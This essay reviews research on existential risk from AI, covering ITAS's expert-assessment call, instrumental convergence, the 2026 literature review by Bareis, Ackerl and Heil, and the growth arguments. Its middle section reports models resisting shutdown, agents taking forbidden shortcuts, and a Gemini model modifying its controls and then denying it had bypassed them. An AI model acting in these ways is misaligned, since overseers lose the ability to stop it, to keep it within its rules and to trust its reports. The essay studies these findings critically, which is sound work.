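Heil's project sought that explanation from outside specialists. ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, a call for an expert assessment that names Heil as the contact, offered up to 70,000 euros for a report due in September 2025. The report was to focus on the conditions for a loss of control and how far these already existed, rather than on the scenarios. It also had to distinguish between verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture, and be understandable to readers who are not computer scientists.

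The call's questions include which capabilities researchers regard as dangerous, which of these current systems have, and how to demonstrate them. Another is whether it makes sense to test capabilities one at a time, since the danger may come from their interaction. Others concern external conditions, such as an AI's access to resources and networks, and the feasibility of technical countermeasures. The call describes the AI in the scenarios as "potentially misanthropic", which is misleading because von Wendt's AI is dangerous as soon as its goal leaves out something people need, even if it does not dislike them.

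ITAS expected the authors to publish their assessment soon after ITAS accepted it. As of July 2026, ITAS had not listed such a report on the project page or said there whether it had awarded the contract.

### The status of instrumental convergence

The most fundamental question in the call concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will adopt the same instrumental goals. ITAS asks whether this is an assumption, a conclusion that necessarily follows from the structure of advanced AI systems, or something else. ITAS defines the thesis as covering all intelligent agents, which makes it too easy to refute, since one agent without such goals would be enough. In the standard formulation, Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals.

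Even this weaker version needs more support than it usually gets. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful for many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and that agents can pursue power without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Von Wendt shows that staying switched on is useful to an AI with a goal. To reach his conclusion about human survival, he would also have to show that the AI has no other goals that restrain it.

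Thorstad thinks current systems have some of this restraint. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. GPT-4o could state the objection, but its answer doesn't show what it would do as an agent with a task to finish.

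In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney partly defends the thesis. He assumes an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value for its goals, and that these goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. An instrumental goal is convergent if most such agents would have reason to pursue it. He finds that power meets this condition in certain senses, but that this often predicts little. If one option brings an agent money and another brings it information, which option gives it more power may depend on its goals. The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

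Instrumental convergence therefore follows by deduction, but only under certain conditions. Companies do not give their systems random goals, and Tarsney is unsure whether training them to have acceptable goals will be hard. Whether the thesis applies to a particular AI depends on how that AI behaves, so ITAS was right to ask for evidence as well.

### Agents and self-preservation since 2024

Von Wendt said in 2024 that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, because they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. This is now partly out of date. By late 2026, AI systems worked as agents, alone or in teams, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But people still give these agents their tasks, and an agent can complete a day's work without having a lasting goal of its own.

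Several experiments have tested whether models resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When clearly instructed to allow it, two of them avoided it in 2 percent of runs or fewer, but the third, Grok 4, still did so in 72 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that even clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

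Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but sees little evidence that they would do so if it led to catastrophe. None of the mathematics problems put anyone in danger, and unclear instructions explain much of the result. This is a fair reading of the experiment, but it is less reassuring for an operator who has to stop a system in an emergency and has no time to find the right wording.

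*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents on more ordinary tasks, such as managing a budget or preserving a long computation. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. The models showed instrumental behaviour in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The 5.1 percent is not a rate of self-preservation, because some of the shortcuts, such as taking another team's budget, had nothing to do with shutdown.

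The differences between conditions are more informative. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the number of cases rose from 4 to 37 out of 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it did not help with the task. This supports von Wendt's idea that usefulness drives such behaviour, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that models were planning strategically against their users. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro modified the controls and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them, which is a good reason not to rely on what GPT-4o told Thorstad.

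Training does not always strengthen these tendencies. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed a small open model through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded it for correct answers. The share of responses with instrumental reasoning rose from 25 percent before this stage to 46 percent early in it, then fell to 12 percent by the end. The result comes from written answers to 76 test questions, and the two AI judges agreed on only about 69 percent of the ratings, so it is weak evidence about large agents. It still counts against the expectation that more optimisation always produces more of this behaviour.

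Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Several of these properties closely match what von Wendt's scenario requires.

| Von Wendt's scenario | Property that Uuk and colleagues assessed | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI plans and acts independently. | Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Its plan includes itself. | Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |
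| It resists shutdown. | Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| It manipulates people. | Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| It spreads through networks. | Autonomous replication | Speculative, because the studies conflict |

"Weakly plausible" means that supporting evidence exists but has serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. The main limitation is that the experiments use artificial settings and may not predict how systems behave in ordinary use. The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, so its judgement, especially on agency, probably understates what systems could do by late 2026. Three of its six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which had campaigned for the pause, but the review's conclusion is more restrained than one would expect from a campaign.

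Uuk and colleagues do not combine their judgements into an overall estimate, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. The ITAS call's question about dangerous interactions between capabilities therefore remains unanswered.

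## The 2026 review of research on existential risk

*AI going rogue?*, the literature study from Heil's project on uncontrollable AI, appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in early 2026. In it, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) ask what academic authors take for granted when they write that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Heil is the third author, after Jascha Bareis and Clemens Ackerl, who contributed equally. All three are responsible for the whole text, so its claims are also Heil's, but no particular passage can be attributed to him.

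The approach draws heavily on vision assessment. Bareis and colleagues think that people can judge how plausible futures like these are, but can't prove or disprove them. They therefore examine the assumptions that make a scenario seem plausible and what its authors leave out.

### How they chose the papers

On 27 September 2024, Heil and his two co-authors searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. They looked for AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", and for phrases such as "uncontrollable AI" and "rogue AI". The search produced 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81. They have put the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025) online, so others can check the selection.

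Bareis and colleagues chose these databases because peer review should guarantee a certain quality of argument. The choice excludes preprints and laboratory reports, where much of the technical work on AI safety and many forecasts of computing power appear. They concede that the databases do not cover every publication or scientific view, but the missing authors they mention are critics of the existential-risk literature. The missing technical work matters at least as much, because they later criticise the field for ignoring hardware and money.

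The search terms also favour papers that use dramatic language. A search for "rogue AI" and "human extinction" will miss an engineer's paper on keeping a model correctable if it uses neither phrase. This explains part of the alarmist rhetoric that Bareis and colleagues report. They also mostly write "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving counts, so a reader cannot tell how common each fault is. Some of their examples, such as a 2017 web essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, are not peer-reviewed articles.

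### What the papers assume

The first research question is how the papers define AI. Many compare it with people, using the Turing test, victories at chess and Go, or benchmarks. Bareis and colleagues object that success in a closed game is weak evidence of general ability, and that the comparison presents machines as humanity's rivals from the start. Other papers list abilities a dangerous system would need, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

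A considerable proportion of the papers link the loss of control to mental states such as consciousness or sentience. Harvey, for example, expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues reply that such papers tend to assume machine consciousness without showing how more computation could produce it. A few papers avoid the problem of definition. Bajgar and Horenovsky start from the rights that AI might violate, such as the right to life, and apply this approach to robotic cleaners as well as to more advanced systems.

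The second question concerns time and probability. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. According to Bareis and colleagues, such figures make authors look like experts on the future and put pressure on readers to act. That is a good reason to distrust false precision. Still, a number has an advantage over the word "speculative" because later events can show it to be badly wrong.

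They find almost nothing on the third question, the material and political conditions. Most papers treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow, and do not discuss chips, electricity, investment, ownership or regulation. One exception is Leggett, who compares uncontrollable AI to corporate capitalism, a machine that already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, return on capital.

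This is the review's most useful finding, because an AI that had escaped control would still need electricity and spare parts. But it applies only to the 81 papers, not the whole field. The search was not designed to find work such as the draft report Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020, which estimated when the computing power for transformative AI would become affordable, or Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which begins with what will be financially feasible and who will have an incentive to build such AI.

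### The checklist and von Wendt's argument

Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a five-part checklist for analysts, policymakers and academics. They do not apply it to von Wendt's argument that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to resist correction, though that argument would be a good test of the checklist.

| Part of the checklist | What it asks | Von Wendt's argument |
|---|---|---|
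| Comparison | Does the text rely on games and benchmarks, or equate machines with people? | He rejects human ability as a yardstick, but compares an AI to a building contractor. |
| Speculative assumptions | Must the AI become conscious? Does the subject change from AI to AGI? What would prove a loss of control? | The AI needs no consciousness. He defines uncontrollability but wants more research into what causes it. |
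| Indicators of development | Does the text calculate probabilities or predict a sudden break? | The argument does not depend on a growth curve. His fear about the present decade needs separate evidence. |
| Social and material setting | Does the text consider money, ownership, infrastructure and regulation? | He considers commercial incentives and the AI Act. The argument still needs an account of how an AI would secure chips, electricity and factories. |
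| Speakers | Who is speaking, for whom, and with what interest? | A novelist and former founder addresses politicians and other decision-makers. Attention may help him, but he asks companies to give up profitable products. |

The argument does fairly well, though the fourth part shows a real gap in it. The criticism of assumed consciousness doesn't apply to it, or to Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out in six premises. The premises are that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at an acceptable cost; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) agents with acceptable goals will be much harder to build than agents with bad goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the agents with bad goals will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity; and (6) that will be an existential catastrophe. A critic can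 dispute any of these premises, but none of them mentions consciousness.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts an older thought experiment with the same structure, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. A machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The machine has a goal and a plan, and the outcome is the same whether or not it feels anything.

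Bareis and colleagues partly hide the difference by listing autonomy with consciousness and sentience as a speculative criterion. They are right if autonomy means self-awareness, as it does in some of their papers. But the word can also mean carrying out a long task without step-by-step instructions, and AI agents could already do a good deal of that in 2026.

Their warning about anthropomorphism is still relevant in another way, because words like "want" and "seek" make it easy to assume that an AI has one overriding goal, when it may have several that restrain each other. Thorstad challenges this assumption in his objection to the power-seeking argument. The checklist has no question about the assumption, or about whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Its questions cover only the argument's vocabulary, setting and author.

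### The growth argument and AI since 2024

The review relies heavily on Thorstad's (2024) article *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue against the idea of a sudden leap in AI. Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Nick Bostrom defends the claim with a simple formula, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of the next improvement.

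Suppose an AI does this research itself, so that the effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If the difficulty of finding improvements stays the same, growth is proportional to *I* and therefore exponential. If the difficulty falls as 1/*I*, growth is proportional to *I*², and intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time, which is 18 months in Bostrom's example. If the difficulty rises in proportion to *I*, it cancels out the growing effort, and growth is linear.

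Thorstad gives five reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers made nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous, it would still be only ten times faster.
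- Chips run into physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

Bostrom took the steady doubling of hardware capacity as evidence that improvement was getting easier. Thorstad replies that sustaining that doubling between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

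AI has progressed quickly since the review's search date. Bareis and colleagues mention the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam as an example of threatening language. The paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the benchmark gave a best score of about 8 percent in early 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2 percent with tools. The review objects that a benchmark is a closed test, but this objection is harder to apply to the new mathematics of 2026, because nobody had the answers beforehand.

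There are also signs of acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR used OpenAI's data on how well its models predict unseen text, and found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Prediction error is not a measure of intelligence, but both the usual scaling laws and the idea of diminishing returns would suggest a slowdown.

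Other evidence fits Thorstad's view better. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent.

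Infrastructure is also still a bottleneck, though companies are spending enormous sums to ease it. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The company had also committed to spend about 895 billion dollars in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

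Two years of fast progress do not refute Thorstad, who disputes predictions of growth sustained over many orders of magnitude. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the sensible middle position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

The review also overstates the growth argument when it presents it as a rebuttal of an "AGI breakthrough". Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and adds that some arguments for existential risk, including Carlsmith's, do not need a singularity. He says that without one, their supporters have to explain how an AI could gain global dominance even though people would have time to react, how an AI with more ordinary abilities could destroy humanity, and why anyone should act now. Von Wendt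 has to explain the same three things. The progress of the last two years makes the third easier to explain, but helps little with the first two.

### Longtermism and the motives of speakers

Bareis and colleagues think that risk calculations help spread longtermism, which they call a questionable ethical framework. They define longtermism as the view that the lives of all possible future people are more valuable than those of people alive today, which implies a duty to maximise the total value in the universe.

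Longtermists usually state their view more modestly than the review does. In Thorstad's summary, they consider improving the distant future one of the most important moral tasks of the present. One can accept that and still think that a person born in 3000 counts exactly as much as a person alive today, because the future then matters through the number of people in it. The review's definition is close to stronger versions of longtermism, in which that number outweighs almost everything else, but it blurs the difference between valuing future people equally and valuing them more.

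The dispute matters less for AI than the review suggests. If von Wendt is right about the timing, the victims would include most people now alive, and people can object to that without a theory about distant generations. Longtermism matters more when the danger is remote or very unlikely, and its supporters multiply a small probability by an immense number of future lives.

The review also mistakenly counts the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen among the longtermist proponents of alarming claims about AI, and writes that their ties to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Andreessen argues the opposite in a 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z. He describes AI as "far from a risk that we should fear", calls its development a moral obligation and complains of hysterical fear in the public debate. Wladawsky-Berger (2023)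 quotes his reason, which is that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". This argument is close to the review's own criticism of anthropomorphism.

Thiel is harder to classify. He gave money to Yudkowsky's institute in its early years, but in June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he feared people could use talk of existential risk to justify a world government.

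Andreessen's case also shows that a speaker's interests cannot settle whether a claim is true. He invests in AI and denies the danger, while Sam Altman runs an AI company and has signed a warning about extinction. Both may profit from what they say. The checklist's question about interests can help explain why a claim gets attention and who benefits, and readers can use it to judge when to look for independent evidence.

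### Present harms and "wishful worries"

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in their corpus are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. The phrase comes from David Brock, who uses it for problems that people would be lucky to have, rather than problems they already suffer from.

The review does not establish this. It shows that many papers contain bad arguments, but a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and better arguments appeared outside the corpus. Bareis and colleagues maintain that nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe, but in that case nobody can calculate that it is low enough to ignore. They could better defend the claim that these papers give policymakers little reason to put the risk first.

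Their best argument for a change of priorities is that politicians and the public have limited attention, and whatever they give to one future they cannot give to another or to the present. This argument does not depend on the phrase. The harms of existing AI, such as its use in policing vulnerable groups, are documented, and so is society's dependence on a few companies' infrastructure, so an official who acts on these problems knows that they exist.

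The review seems to have drawn no published reply, but other researchers had already tested the claim that existential risk is a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential stories raised belief in AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the studies. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about existential risk throughout. In the second study, readers of these stories rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this did not recur in the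 larger third study. Bareis and colleagues submitted their review four months after these results came out and do not cite them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says they leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention, because a few headlines in a survey cannot show how a ministry divides its budget. The attention argument is most plausible for these resources, because a research team that spends two years on uncontrollable AI, as Heil's did, cannot spend the same two years on biased hiring software.

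Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined the politics and found the claim of distraction largely unsupported. One of their examples is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk that Bareis and colleagues cite as a sign of the movement's influence. They also doubt that attention is always fixed, since worry about extreme risks can strengthen the case for regulating AI today. They admit some trade-offs, for instance that removing bias from training data helps against discrimination but may do nothing about an AI that resists control. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, so the checklist's question about interests also applies here.

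*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Kasirzadeh describes one such connection. Most of the literature is about a single decisive event, but on her "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, which gradually weaken societies until another shock causes a collapse they cannot recover from. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

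Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is as hard to verify as a sudden takeover, and societies may repair the damage as it occurs. Bareis and colleagues recommend studying ownership, infrastructure and institutions to turn attention from hypothetical catastrophes to the present. If Kasirzadeh is right, this research would also help to show how a catastrophe could come about, which would be a better reason to do it.
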